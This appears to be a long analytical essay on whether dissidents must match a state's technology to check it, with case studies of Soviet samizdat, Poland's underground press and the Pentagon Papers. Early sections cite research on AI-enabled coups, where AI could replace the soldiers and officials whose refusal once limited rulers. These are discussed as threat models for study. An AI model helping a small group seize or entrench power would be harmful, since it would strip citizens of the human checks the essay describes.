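# Low-Tech Dissent and Exposure Against Technologically Superior States

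## What counts as checking a stronger state

Low-tech dissent is opposition to a government using tools that are cheap and widely available at the time, such as a typewriter in the 1960s, a photocopier in 1971 or a phone today. Dissidents usually face a state with an army, a secret police and much influence over what the press prints. Soviet dissidents retyped an underground news bulletin for about fifteen years. An American defence analyst photocopied a secret history of the Vietnam War and gave it to newspapers. In 2000 a Peruvian television channel showed a tape of the intelligence chief bribing a congressman, and the president was out of office by the end of the year. In 2026 Iranians sent phone footage out of their country by satellite. Only some of these efforts had much effect on what a government did.

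The older cases bear on whether those who check a powerful state must match its technology, a question that artificial intelligence has made more pressing. States already use AI against their own populations and others. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) traced six such systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, including licence-plate readers and vans with live facial recognition. They note that state surveillance is older than AI, but that AI sharply cuts the money and labour needed for large-scale surveillance. A government that relied on AI much more heavily for surveillance, propaganda, administration or force, and so needed fewer human helpers, would be an AI-enabled regime. The older cases are indirect evidence about such a regime, since most of the states in them relied on clerks, informers and conscripts.

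### Checks and publicity

A check is anything that makes a state stop, reverse or delay an abuse of power, or that penalizes it for one. Suppose a newspaper prints photographs of a secret prison. Closing the prison would be a check, and so would a vote in parliament to cut the budget of the agency that ran it. A year's delay in opening a second prison would also count, though it would be a small check. If the government moves the prisoners to another secret site and carries on, the newspaper has publicized the abuse but not checked it, however many people saw the pictures.

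The distinction between publicity and its effects matters because publicity is much easier to measure, so it tends to be used as a proxy for them. In *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability*, Jonathan Fox questions the assumption that openness produces accountability. He argues that exposure works through shame, which some rulers lack. A government can also respond to exposure with an inquiry that leads nowhere. Sania and colleagues call such procedures "symbolic safeguards", meaning accountability processes without meaningful enforcement, which the state can use for its own purposes.

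Defining a check by its results covers both the fall of a president and a postponed trial, so the size of a check has to be assessed separately. Some checks also leave no record, as when an official drops a plan because it might leak. The American political scientist Gene Sharp made a similar point about power in general in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (1990), where he wrote that power may be a reserve capacity, with influence "merely by its existence". Famous exposures therefore give an incomplete picture of what exposure does, and the missing part could be large.

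### Four kinds of capability parity

A group has capability parity when its means are comparable to the state's. At least four kinds of parity are worth separating, though people often speak of it as a single thing that a group has or lacks.

Parity in force is the most familiar kind, and a breakaway province has it if its troops can hold off the national army. A group has parity in surveillance if it can watch the state as well as the state watches the group. Citizens would have it if they could follow every police car in a city as easily as the police follow citizens' cars. Public reach means being able to put a message before a mass audience, and an opposition television channel has parity in reach if it has as many viewers as the state broadcaster. Analysis means making sense of a lot of material quickly. A newspaper would match a ministry in analysis if its staff and software could search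 a million leaked files as fast as the ministry's could.

Sania and colleagues group invasive monitoring and the monopoly of news channels together as "information control". The two are better treated separately here, because a state may watch nearly everyone and still fail to keep a foreign radio station off the air.

Public reach is the only one of the four that a weak group can borrow. Someone with a camcorder has no mass audience but can give the tape to a broadcaster that does. The broadcaster then acts as an amplifier, a larger body that carries a weak actor's message to many people. This makes it hard to say whether the group matched the state. The person with the camcorder plainly did not, but someone between the camera and the audience may have had means quite close to the state's own. Anyone who considers only the camera will underestimate how much technology was needed.

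### Three routes from information to constraint

A document or tape can check a state only if people act on it. This happens in three main ways: people the ruler depends on defect, citizens coordinate with one another, and courts, legislatures or foreign governments impose penalties.

Defection is refusal by soldiers, police, officials or allies to keep serving the ruler. In Sharp's classic explanation, it matters because rulers have no power of their own. They draw it from six sources: authority, the number of people who obey, the skills of those people, habits and beliefs that favour obedience, material resources, and the ability to punish. All six depend on cooperation, including punishment, which someone loyal has to carry out. Sharp adds that rulers need more help as their control becomes more extensive and detailed, so on his view a state that tries to watch everything becomes more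 dependent on its watchers.

Officials may defect when they learn what they are serving, but learning what their colleagues are likely to do may matter more. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain why in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Soldiers mostly want to avoid bloodshed and end up on the winning side, so each backs whoever he thinks the others will back. A plotter with a tenth of the army can win by seizing a few buildings and the radio station and announcing that the matter is settled. This can work even when most of the remaining soldiers would prefer the old government, because they don't know that the others share their preference. Outside of coups, the same mechanism can weaken a regime that looked solid the day before, if credible news spreads that units are refusing orders.

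Citizens face the same problem, which economists model as a game. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) uses the standard version. Each of a very large number of citizens either attacks the regime and loses *t*, which is between 0 and 1, or stays home and loses nothing. If the share who attack reaches θ, the regime falls and each attacker gains 1. Suppose everyone knows θ, and it lies between 0 and 1. If a citizen expects all the others to attack, she expects the regime to fall, so she attacks for a net gain of 1 − *t*. If she expects nobody else to attack, she would lose *t* for no gain, so she stays home. Both outcomes are stable, even with the same citizens and the same grievance. More generally, she attacks when she thinks the probability of success is greater than *t*.

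The outcome here depends entirely on what people expect of one another. A public event changes those expectations because people see it while knowing that others see it too. This creates common knowledge: everyone knows a thing, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Ten thousand leaflets read in private may spread the same facts as one broadcast without creating common knowledge. An exposure can therefore matter even if it tells nobody anything new. Under a harsh government, many people practise preference falsification, hiding their real opinions because stating them is dangerous, so each lacks evidence of what the others think. Once enough people reveal their opinions, others may follow in a threshold cascade, in which each person joins when enough others have.

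The state can also work on expectations. Lukyanov and Makhmudova (2025), in *Public Communication in Regime Change games*, model a contest in which a government and an opposition leader both know the regime's true strength and spend resources to shift what citizens believe about it. A regime on the brink of collapse does best to spend nothing on propaganda, while the opposition keeps spending, and spends more when citizens lose little by attacking and have precise private information. The result depends on citizens taking what reaches them at face value. People who have lived with an official press for decades often don't, so treating the model as a forecast would be rash.

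Penalties need fewer brave people than the other routes, but more institutions. A court must convict, a legislature must cut off money, or a foreign government must suspend aid or arms sales. GSDRC's *Enforcement and sanctions*, a guide for development agencies, stresses that disclosure cannot make up for missing institutions. It cites the political scientist Andreas Schedler's point that accountability requires punishing bad behaviour as well as producing data and argument. Where the ruler controls the courts and the legislature, only foreign governments can impose penalties, and they have their own interests to weigh. The routes also overlap, because a penalty can produce a defection. For example, a general who fears a foreign travel ban may start to hesitate about his orders.

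### Two positions on matching the state

Some argue that power stays in check only if several parties have comparable AI. Chatham House, a London policy institute, published a strong version of this view, which holds that the concentration of power is a fundamental risk of AI that "can only be mitigated" by decentralising and democratising access. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) applies checks and balances to AI through competing open, public and private lines of development and a public AI infrastructure, so that neither governments nor citizens depend wholly on companies for their AI. Others look to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that these models could determine whether people become free yeomen or corporate serfs. It then gives the case against them, chiefly that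 criminals could run the same models for hacking or for advice on weapons.

This position rests on relative advantage. Politics is partly a contest of planning, persuasion and legal manoeuvre. If only the ruler has a very capable adviser, the ruler will tend to win such contests, even when the opposition has better evidence.

Sharp holds the other position, that rulers are kept in check by their need for human cooperation. Brian Martin's review essay *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* calls this the consent theory of power, where consent includes passive acquiescence as well as active support. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) similarly argues that modern states rely on widespread voluntary compliance to collect taxes and keep order, and that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services. If that is right, a dissident doesn't need the ruler's equipment as long as she can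 reach the people who operate it. Sharp warns that a united ruling minority can deal with unorganised subjects one at a time, so noncooperation has to be widespread and continue through the punishment that follows.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, offers a premise for each view. For the cooperation view, it observes that even dictators rely on others today, and it calls human reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders a crucial check on power throughout history. For the parity view, it argues that if everyone had access to the AI capabilities useful for seizing power, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because different actors could hold one another back. The two premises are compatible because the paper is about AI far beyond what existed in 2025, which might replace the soldiers and officials whose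 refusal used to limit a ruler's power.

Forethought would share AI for strategy widely, give AI for cyber operations first to those who defend critical systems, and keep military AI away from the public altogether, with several government bodies overseeing it. That is close to parity in analysis without parity in force, so the word "only" in the strong parity claim needs care. A single clear case in which people constrained a state, while neither they nor anyone who helped them had comparable means, would count against the claim as a general rule about states. Cases in which a big newspaper or a foreign parliament was decisive would still be consistent with a weaker version, in which somebody has to be the state's equal at something.

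### Five questions for each case

To compare a bundle of typescripts with a satellite link, it helps to ask the same things of both:

1. What was the tool, and what did it cost?
2. What advantage did the state have?
3. Who carried the message to a large audience?
4. Who acted on it?
5. What changed, and how soon, compared with what would probably have happened anyway?

An assessment should count a method's risks as well as its price, since carbon paper is cheap but using it can lead to prison. It should also separate the kinds of advantage a state has, because a government may be far ahead in force but only slightly ahead in reach. Finally, it should distinguish the tool that carried the information from the person who acted on it, to avoid crediting the tool with work that an editor, a judge or a colonel did.

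The last question is the hardest, and the answers will often be guesses. Governments that suffer an exposure are frequently in trouble already, from an economic crisis, a split in the ruling party or a lost war. If a tape comes out a month before a president falls, it may have caused his fall, hastened it or merely coincided with it. Timing helps a little, as does any surviving evidence of what officials said to each other at the time.

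The comparison should also include failures, because people remember the leak that brought down a government, and a collection of such cases will make leaking look powerful whatever the true odds. If the same cheap camera was used in both a success and a failure, it can't explain the difference, and researchers have to look elsewhere, such as at the audience, the army or the courts. Even a collection that includes failures will over-represent successes, because the most complete failures, in which the police found the film before anyone else saw it, are hardly ever recorded.

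## Samizdat: typewritten news in the Soviet Union, 1968 to 1983

Samizdat, from the Russian for "self" and "publish", refers to texts that people in the Soviet bloc copied and passed on privately to escape censorship. Until the mid-1960s most of it was literature. Then the state began trying writers for their writing, and spectators began taking notes. Frida Vigdorova secretly recorded the 1964 trial of the poet Joseph Brodsky, and her account circulated in samizdat and later in the West. The court sent Brodsky to forced labour in the north, but the authorities commuted his sentence after 18 months because of international pressure (Brown, 2017, *Underground News in the USSR*). This was a small check on the state, since it helped one man.

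*A Chronicle of Current Events* turned this kind of note-taking into a regular news service. Natalia Gorbanevskaya, a poet and translator on maternity leave, produced the first issue, dated 30 April 1968. It had twenty-odd typed pages, mostly about a recent political trial in Moscow. Later issues had regular sections on arrests, labour camps and psychiatric hospitals. Within a year the editors were reporting from 34 places and within ten years from 233, according to the Russian news site NeMoskva (2024). They gave almost no opinions and corrected mistakes in later issues. Several of them were scientists, which may explain the dry style. The style was also useful because readers didn't know who the editors were and could judge the news only by whether it kept turning out to be true.

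### Copying by sixes

A typist could make six copies at once, a top sheet and five carbons. If every recipient did the same, the second round would yield 36 copies, the third 216 and the fourth 1,296. The four rounds together would produce 1,554 copies from 259 typings.

The last issue to circulate ran to 115 pages, according to a note in the Bukovsky Archive's *A Chronicle of Current Events* (2016), a translation of secret-police papers. At ten minutes a page, one typing of that issue would take about 19 hours, and all 259 typings would take nearly 5,000 hours.

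Most readers presumably passed their copy on without retyping it. If a share *p* of readers retype it, each copy leads on average to 6*p* new ones, so the chain grows if more than one reader in six retypes it and dies out if fewer do. If one in three does, the four rounds yield 6, 12, 24 and 48 copies, or 90 in all. The numbers also stayed down because police seized copies, the bottom carbons were faint, cheap paper fell apart, and friends tended to pass copies to people who already had one.

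*"Chronicle of Current Events" is 35* (Caucasian Knot, 2003) puts the *Chronicle*'s circulation at "tens and hundreds of copies". Nobody can have counted them properly, because the editors told readers never to trace a copy back through the people who had passed it on. One copy might also have a dozen readers, so the number of copies is a poor guide to the size of the audience.

### How the state controlled copying

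The Soviet Union guarded its photocopiers closely. An émigré who had edited a children's magazine in Leningrad described the rules in The New York Review of Books. Each machine stood in a separate room with an iron door and either a barred window or no window, and anyone who wanted a copy needed a supervisor's written permission. People without permission bribed the operators with a bar of chocolate, or with 20 to 30 kopecks a page for larger jobs. The operators readily copied sheet music but checked any printed text carefully, because copying a political one could send them to prison.

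The state couldn't lock up typewriters in the same way, because offices and students needed them for ordinary work. Gorbanevskaya bought an old Olympia for 45 rubles to write her thesis, according to another article in The New York Review of Books. The émigré editor gives a photocopier operator's pay as 80 rubles a month, so the typewriter cost a little over half a month's wages for that job.

Police could try to trace a typescript to a machine, since worn or crooked letters differ between typewriters. Czechoslovakia's State Security did this, according to *Věra Jirousová's Remington typewriter* (Muzeum literatury), and Soviet investigators also compared seized texts with suspects' machines. Romania went further in 1983 and made owners register their typewriters and submit samples of the type. But even a perfect match identified only the last person to type the text. Each retyping was done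 on a different machine, so a copy seized in Novosibirsk might reveal nothing about the editors in Moscow.

The KGB, the Soviet secret police, therefore mainly targeted people. On 11 June 1968, six weeks after the date on the first issue, its chairman, Yuri Andropov, sent the Party leadership a memo saying that Gorbanevskaya and two others had produced the issue. By December 1970 he was reporting that about 300 people in Moscow, Leningrad, Kiev and other cities produced dissident texts. That report, in the Bukovsky Archive's *Changes in samizdat* (2016), mentions criminal charges for some of them and "prophylactic measures", which ranged from warnings to pressure at work, for people under their influence. At least 700 people had signed petitions against the Moscow trial that filled the first issue, and many of them lost their jobs, university places or Party membership.

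Some faced psychiatric confinement, which was worse than prison. The KGB arrested Gorbanevskaya in December 1969, and psychiatrists declared her unfit to stand trial. Doctors in a psychiatric prison in Kazan gave her haloperidol, a drug for hallucinations, although she had none. They withheld the medicines that relieve its side effects, and she felt as if she were in chains. In an interview published by the Institute of Modern Russia, she said the worst part was not knowing how long it would last, since "treatment" has no fixed term. When a friend asked whether she would have traded her two years and two months there for three years in a camp, she said she would have traded them for seven.

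Within weeks, Andropov knew who was making the Chronicle, yet it lasted another fifteen years. The most likely explanation is that the leadership held back. It no longer wanted terror on Stalin's scale, and in the 1970s it was seeking trade and arms agreements with the West. The KGB was also less thorough than its reputation suggests. Its reports to the Party leadership mentioned Alexander Daniel, the son of an imprisoned writer, while he was still at school. He started working on the Chronicle in 1973, but the KGB didn't open a surveillance file on him until 1977.

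### Issue 28 and the campaign to stop it

Issue 28 of the Chronicle is dated 31 December 1972, but nobody could read it until May 1974, and its main news story was about what had caused the delay.

In 1972 the KGB arrested Pyotr Yakir and Victor Krasin, who had helped produce the Chronicle, and opened an investigation called Case 24. Both men were threatened with execution, broke, and gave evidence. In November Yakir passed on a warning that every new issue would lengthen his and Krasin's sentences and bring new arrests. Investigators confirmed that there would be arrests and added that they would not necessarily pick people who had worked on the issue. The warning appears in issue 28's report, which the translation site A Chronicle of Current Events put online in 2013 as *Case 24 (part one)*. On 3 January 1973 the KGB arrested Irina Belogorodskaya. *Case 24 (part two)* (2013) cites her husband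 as saying that an investigator linked her arrest to issue 27 while knowing that she had played no part in it.

The tactic worked because it moved the punishment onto other people. An editor who was ready to go to prison for her own work might not be ready to send a friend there, and the Chronicle stopped. *The Trial of Yakir & Krasin* (2013) reports that investigators questioned more than 200 people and filled 150 volumes as part of this effort. Around then, *Time*'s *Soviet Union crackdown on dissent* reported that some Western observers expected the biggest crackdown since Stalin's death.

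The Chronicle's revival began almost by accident, as Daniel recalled in Morev's interview *Alexander Daniel* (2015). In the summer of 1973 a friend, Mark Gelshtein, told him that a group was ready to restart it and wanted the old editors' blessing. Daniel went to Tatyana Velikanova, who had helped keep the Chronicle going after Gorbanevskaya's arrest, and she gave him the accumulated material. He then learned that Gelshtein was the group's only member. The two of them, both inexperienced, began compiling issues 28, 29 and 30 at the same time.

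Much of issue 28 concerned prisoners, and it reported the death of the poet Yury Galanskov in a camp where doctors had neglected his bleeding ulcer. Relatives often carried news out of the camps, as Daniel had after visiting his father. The samizdat scholar Ann Komaromi told Alfaro that readers elsewhere passed reports back along the chain of people that had brought them their copy of the Chronicle. A reader in Siberia could therefore contribute without learning an editor's name.

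By February 1974 Daniel and Gelshtein had rough drafts. Velikanova passed them to the biologist Sergei Kovalyov, who revised them. In May Kovalyov, Velikanova and Tatyana Khodorovich called in foreign journalists, gave them the new issues and named themselves as the distributors. This presumably weakened the hostage threat, since three people had now openly taken responsibility. The KGB arrested Kovalyov later that year, and a court sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp.

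From there, some copies went to trusted typists, who made the first set of six, and then to readers such as Vera Chalidze, a young Moscow woman who retyped the Chronicle at home. She remembered constantly fearing that she was being followed when she carried a copy, but also finding it exciting. Other copies went abroad. The Blinken OSA Archivum's *Letters and Documents* recording (1974) contains a 22-minute Radio Liberty programme, dated 6 June, on issue 28. Radio Liberty was therefore broadcasting news that had been delayed for seventeen months within about a month of the press conference.

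### The amplifiers

Radio Liberty, a Munich station funded by the American government, broadcast to the Soviet Union in the country's own languages. In 1968 it set up a small unit under Peter Dornan to collect samizdat and prepare it for broadcast. Mario Corti, who later ran the station's Russian service, tells the unit's history in the Cold War Radio Museum's *The Year 1968 in the History of Samizdat*. By the end of 1971 the station had selected about 3,000 texts. Dornan's staff checked names and facts against Soviet newspapers, transcripts of Soviet broadcasts and files on Soviet officials. Dissidents typing in Moscow could not have done this kind of checking, so they relied on the station for analysis as well as for reaching a wider audience.

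Most texts arrived as photocopies from émigrés, scholars and organisations. Diplomats, including Americans and Canadians, carried the Chronicle out of the country in their official bags, and others used press pouches or their own luggage. The historian Friederike Kind-Kovács writes that the radios ran a smuggling system with agents on both sides of the border. Corti flatly denies this, though as a former manager he had reason to defend the station.

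Amnesty International began publishing the Chronicle in English in February 1971. Amnesty's *A Chronicle of Current Events* (1972) reports that issue 26 began circulating in Moscow on about 24 July 1972 and reached the West so quickly that the translators published it together with issue 25. The English edition gave foreign journalists and politicians names and dates they could raise with Soviet officials.

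Western broadcasters and newspapers also decided what to leave out. Voice of America, Washington's other Russian-language station, would not broadcast samizdat at the time. In 1968 a New York Times correspondent turned down an essay by the physicist Andrei Sakharov because he thought it was a forgery, and a Dutch newspaper printed it first. The Chronicle benefited from its record of accuracy. Martin Dewhirst, a Glasgow lecturer who helped prepare texts for Radio Liberty, told Brown that each new issue went straight to the top of the pile.

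Corti says that more Soviet citizens heard samizdat than read it. This is probably true, since listening at home was much safer than owning a typescript, but he gives no figures. The best figures come from Radio Liberty's researchers, who interviewed tens of thousands of Soviet travellers abroad. Eugene Parta, who directed the research, estimated in *Discovering the Hidden Listener* (2007) that about a quarter of Soviet adults heard some Western station in a typical week in the 1980s. Travellers had passed political vetting and were better educated than most people, so the researchers corrected the sample with a statistical model. The estimate covers all programmes on all Western stations, including music, and nobody knows how many people heard the 22 minutes on issue 28. Soviet transmitters jammed Radio Liberty until 1988, which reduced its audience.

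Some people also doubted samizdat's importance at the time. The catalogue in the Bukovsky Archive's *CPSU and Suppression of Dissent* lists a 1973 KGB memo about a CIA study of Radio Liberty and summarizes its conclusion as samizdat's role being "over-estimated". It is unclear whether this was the CIA's view or the KGB's, and the KGB had its own reasons to tell its superiors this.

### The end of the Chronicle

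Harassment drove Khodorovich abroad in 1977. The KGB arrested Velikanova in 1979 and seized issue 59 in 1980, when it was nearly finished. It arrested the last editor, Yury Shikhanovich, in November 1983, and issue 65 never circulated.

It is hard to name a Soviet policy that the Chronicle changed in those fifteen years. It may have protected some prisoners by making their names known abroad, and it certainly made a lot of work for the KGB. It also linked Crimean Tatars, Baptists, Lithuanian Catholics and Jews who wanted to emigrate, groups that Shatz's *Chronicle of Current Events* describes as previously isolated. But the KGB closed it, and it did not lead soldiers or officials to defect in any number.

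### Did samizdat help end Soviet rule?

The best argument that samizdat had a larger effect rests on the Helsinki Final Act, which the Soviet Union signed in 1975 with the United States, Canada and nearly all of Europe. Soviet leaders wanted the other countries to accept Europe's post-war borders, and in return they made promises on human rights. In 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and others founded the Moscow Helsinki Group to document how the state broke those promises and to send the evidence to the other signatories. Similar groups followed in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia.

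The groups drew on people and habits from the Chronicle. Ludmilla Alexeyeva had typed it since 1968, joined the Moscow group in 1976 and had to emigrate in February 1977. In America she prepared the group's documents for publication and presented programmes on Radio Liberty, according to the biographical note in her *Europa dysydentów* (under the Polish spelling Aleksiejewa). The Moscow group disbanded in 1982. By then most of its members were in prison, in internal exile or abroad.

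The political scientist Daniel Thomas argues in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that these promises gave dissidents a standard that foreign governments had also signed, which made repression more damaging to the governments that used it. *Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War* (2011), by the historian Sarah Snyder, follows the same network and credits activists and sympathetic Western politicians with keeping human rights on the agenda of East–West talks. This gave Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985 and wanted better relations with the West, a reason to release political prisoners, and Velikanova came home in 1987.

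Other historians look for the causes inside the Party and the economy. Archie Brown, in *The Gorbachev Factor* (1996), gives most weight to Gorbachev's own choices. Stephen Kotkin argues in *Armageddon Averted* (2001) that the Soviet Union was declining but could have lingered for years, and that reform by believing Communists brought it down. Yegor Gaidar, the economist who led Russia's first post-Soviet reforms, stressed the fall in oil prices in the mid-1980s, which cut the income that paid for imported grain.

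The timing supports this second group. The Chronicle had stopped appearing sixteen months before Gorbachev took office, and dissidents were in no position to force anything on him. If samizdat had an influence, it was probably on the content of the reforms. *Glasnost* (openness) had been a dissident demand since 1965, when protesters in Moscow called for an open trial for two writers. Andropov's 1970 report summarised a samizdat article that proposed looser control of the press, more self-management for workers and a new system of elections. The leadership therefore had these proposals on file fifteen years before Gorbachev took power, and he later tried versions of all three.

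A resemblance is weak evidence of influence, though. Andropov noted that many of these ideas came from Yugoslavia, the Czechoslovak reformers of 1968 and Western communist parties, and Party reformers could have found them there without samizdat. Without the Chronicle, the economic trouble would almost certainly still have come, and Gorbachev would probably still have attempted reform. Political prisoners might have waited longer for release, and a freer press would have had fewer documents about the recent past to print. Gorbanevskaya thought that she and her friends had made "some small contribution" to the fall of communism, and it is hard to show that they made a larger one.

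### Poland's underground press

Some Soviet dissidents thought the movement had chosen the wrong method. In "The Polish Revolution", an essay that circulated anonymously in samizdat in 1982, the mathematician Abram Fet accused the dissidents of "legalistic squabbling" with a state that had no intention of keeping its own laws. He wanted underground organisation alongside legal protest, as in Poland.

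Poland's underground publishers worked on a larger scale than a chain of typists could match. From the late 1970s they used duplicators and printing presses, and in the 1980s the weekly *Tygodnik Mazowsze* ran to tens of thousands of copies an issue. Much of the equipment, ink and money came from abroad, including from trade unions, émigrés and the CIA. Seth Jones describes the CIA's secret programme in *A Covert Action* (2018).

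The presses account for much of the difference in circulation, but Polish publishers also had readers who were already organised. The independent trade union Solidarity had nearly ten million members in 1981, while Soviet samizdat on paper rarely went beyond educated circles in the big cities. Even so, the Polish government imposed martial law that December and banned the union the following year, and the underground press could not reverse either decision. The government agreed to talks with Solidarity only in 1989, after new strikes, years of economic failure and clear signs that Gorbachev would not send troops.

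## The Pentagon Papers, 1971

On the night of 1 October 1969, Daniel Ellsberg began copying a secret government history of the Vietnam War on a Xerox machine at a Los Angeles advertising agency. He could use the machine because it belonged to a friend of a friend, whereas photocopiers in the Soviet Union were kept behind iron doors. Newspapers published parts of the history in June 1971 and named it the Pentagon Papers. The government went to court to stop them and lost in the Supreme Court within three weeks. The war continued, and in 1974 President Richard Nixon resigned over the Watergate scandal, which had grown partly out of his efforts to punish Ellsberg.

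### Copying the study

Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, commissioned the history in June 1967, when he was losing faith in the war. Thirty-six analysts, half of them serving officers, worked mainly from his department's files. By January 1969 they had filled 47 volumes with about 3,000 pages of narrative and 4,000 pages of documents. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Pentagon Papers* (2007) explains that the officials in charge, Morton Halperin and Leslie Gelb, marked it "Top Secret—Sensitive". They added "Sensitive", which was not an official classification, to warn that disclosure would be embarrassing.

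Only 15 copies of the study existed. Two were at RAND, a research organisation that did much of its work for the Pentagon. Ellsberg, an analyst at RAND, had been a Marine officer and a Pentagon aide, had spent two years in Vietnam, and had worked on the study for several months. To read the RAND copies, he needed the consent of two of the three officials who had deposited them. Gelb was reluctant but agreed after Halperin spoke up for Ellsberg. So Ellsberg, unlike the burglars who took FBI files in 1971, had permission to read what he leaked.

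Ellsberg carried the volumes out in his briefcase at night, a batch at a time, copied them with a former colleague, Anthony Russo, and returned them in the morning. The copying was cheap. When a reporter later duplicated the set at commercial shops, his newspaper sent him $400, or about six cents a page if that covered everything. The risk of prison mattered more than the expense. The government had already collected the evidence and written it up, which spared Ellsberg much of the labour that the *Chronicle*'s editors in Moscow had to do themselves.

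### From the Senate to the New York Times

Ellsberg wanted a senator to release the study. After talking to a lawyer, he thought prosecutors were less likely to charge him for giving it to Congress than to the press, and he expected hearings to carry more weight than newspaper articles. The Intercept's *How Neil Sheehan Really Got the Pentagon Papers* (2023) describes how he handed part of it to William Fulbright, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, in November 1969. He did this in front of Fulbright's staff so that the senator couldn't later deny knowing about it. Fulbright was interested at first but came to fear the consequences of publicising stolen secrets, and he declined in December 1970. George McGovern, Gaylord Nelson and Charles Mathias turned Ellsberg down in early 1971.

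The Constitution protects senators from legal action over what they say in the chamber, so they probably feared political damage more than prison. Mike Gravel of Alaska did put a large part of the study into the official record, but only at the end of June 1971, after newspapers had taken the risk of publishing parts of it.

Ellsberg then approached Neil Sheehan, a New York Times reporter who had covered the war. Sheehan already had about 1,000 pages, because Ellsberg had lent them to a left-wing think tank and its researchers had secretly passed them on. In March 1971 Ellsberg let him read everything except four volumes on peace negotiations in a Cambridge apartment. Sheehan could take notes but was not to copy anything until the Times committed to the story. When Ellsberg went on holiday, he left Sheehan the key. Sheehan and his wife Susan checked into a motel as Mr and Mrs Thompson and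 took 60 pounds of documents to a copy shop in shopping bags, according to an account cited in ProPublica's *Seeing the Pentagon Papers in a New Light*.

Sheehan and a colleague worked through the documents in the New York Hilton for three months, as the colleague recalls in American Heritage's *How We Exposed Secret Pentagon Papers* (2021). Meanwhile, Sheehan kept telling Ellsberg that the Times was undecided. He said years later that Ellsberg had talked to so many people that one of them was bound to alert the government.

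The newspaper's law firm advised against publishing. Abe Rosenthal, the top editor, wondered for a time whether student activists had forged the papers to trap the newspaper, according to Nieman Lab's *The New York Times worried that publishing the Pentagon Papers would destroy the newspaper* (2023). He decided to go ahead and persuaded the publisher to agree. The editors chose 134 documents and wrote their own summaries, since hardly anyone would have read the original. Gelb later estimated that they had used about five per cent of the study.

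### The injunction and the spare copies

The first article appeared on Sunday 13 June, next to a wedding photograph of Nixon's daughter. Television and the wire services ignored it for most of a day. No one asked the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, about it in his television interview that Sunday. Nixon told an aide that he hadn't read it. The study stopped in 1968, before he took office, and he could see that it mostly damaged Presidents Kennedy and Johnson.

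Historians disagree about why Nixon changed his mind. David Rudenstine argues in *The Day the Presses Stopped* (1996) that Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, persuaded him by saying he would look weak if he did nothing. The National Security Archive, a research group that published the White House tapes of those days, only partly supports this account. Kissinger and Nixon did work each other up by telephone on Sunday afternoon, but on Monday evening Nixon still wanted to prosecute the leakers and leave the newspaper alone.

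Then another aide, John Ehrlichman, called with a message from Attorney General John Mitchell that the government would probably lose the right to prosecute the Times unless it warned the paper that night. Nixon asked Mitchell whether the government had ever done this to a newspaper, and Mitchell said it had. That was true of warnings but not of court orders against publication, and Mitchell didn't mention that an order might follow. The Miller Center's *The Pentagon Papers*, a history based on the tapes, puts the decision at less than ten minutes. Mitchell then sent the Times a telegram, which went first to a fish company in Brooklyn by mistake.

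The Times refused to stop. On 15 June Murray Gurfein, a federal judge on his first case, ordered it to suspend publication until he could hold a full hearing, and it obeyed. No American government had won such an order against a newspaper on grounds of national security before.

Ellsberg already had copies of the study hidden in friends' apartments. He and his wife Patricia had made them in March, working for days with hardly any sleep, because a Boston Globe article had mentioned the study and they expected the FBI. He now went into hiding, while a small group led by the historian Gar Alperovitz delivered a set to the Washington Post, which began publishing on 18 June. When the government sued the Post as well, the Globe took over, followed by papers in Chicago, St Louis and elsewhere. Counts of the newspapers involved range from 17 to 19.

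Alperovitz's group could supply another newspaper with just a box of paper, and the government needed a new lawsuit to stop each one. A lawyer advising the Post asked whether Nixon was going to "put every major editor and publisher in jail".

### What the Supreme Court decided

Both trial judges ruled against the government, but on 23 June the two appeals courts reached opposite results. The Supreme Court heard the cases together on 26 June and ruled for the newspapers, six to three, on 30 June. Justice Harlan, who dissented, complained that the briefs had reached the justices less than two hours before the hearing.

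The unsigned opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971) takes up about a page. It deals with prior restraint, meaning an order that forbids publication in advance. The Constitution creates a heavy presumption against such orders, and the Court held that the government had not met the "heavy burden" of justifying one here. All nine justices also wrote separately, and the six in the majority had different reasons:

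- Hugo Black and William Douglas thought that the government could never stop the press from publishing news.
- William Brennan would have allowed it only with proof that publication would directly and immediately cause something like the loss of a troopship at sea.
- Thurgood Marshall objected that Congress had refused in 1917 and 1957 to pass laws that would have covered this case, so judges should not supply the missing power.
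- Potter Stewart and Byron White believed that publishing some of the documents would harm the country. Stewart could not say that it would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", and White stressed that Congress had not authorised orders of this kind.

If Stewart and White had voted the other way, the newspapers would have lost five to four. Their doubts show the limits of the victory, since a government might still win with stronger evidence of immediate harm or under a new law. White also doubted that an order could still do much good when so many people had the documents, so the spare copies also mattered in court.

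The justices also left open whether the government could punish newspapers after they published. White reviewed the criminal code and wrote that he would have "no difficulty" upholding convictions under some sections even where he would refuse an injunction. Justice Department memos released in 2022 show that officials considered charging the newspapers and individual reporters but decided against it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. The ruling did not help Ellsberg, who had surrendered two days earlier to face charges under the Espionage Act. Prosecutors used the same law again after the NSA leak of 2013.

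The Supreme Court's ruling was a clear check on censorship, and it came quickly, after the Times had been barred from publishing the papers for 15 days. Without it, the appeals court's decision would have sent the newspaper back for more hearings, with some of the material still blocked.

### Opinion about the war

Ellsberg hoped that Americans would turn against the war once they read what he had read. Gallup had been asking since 1965 whether sending troops to Vietnam was a mistake. *Iraq Versus Vietnam* (Newport and Carroll) gives most of the figures below, and *Judged Vietnam Had Been a Mistake When U.S. Troop Withdrawals Began* (Heimlich, 2007) gives the date of the last one.

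| When Gallup asked | Said it was a mistake |
|---|---|
| August 1965 | 24% |
| October 1967 | 47% |
| August 1968 | 53% |
| 1969 and 1970, average | 55% |
| 1971, average | 60% |
| Early January 1973 | 60% |

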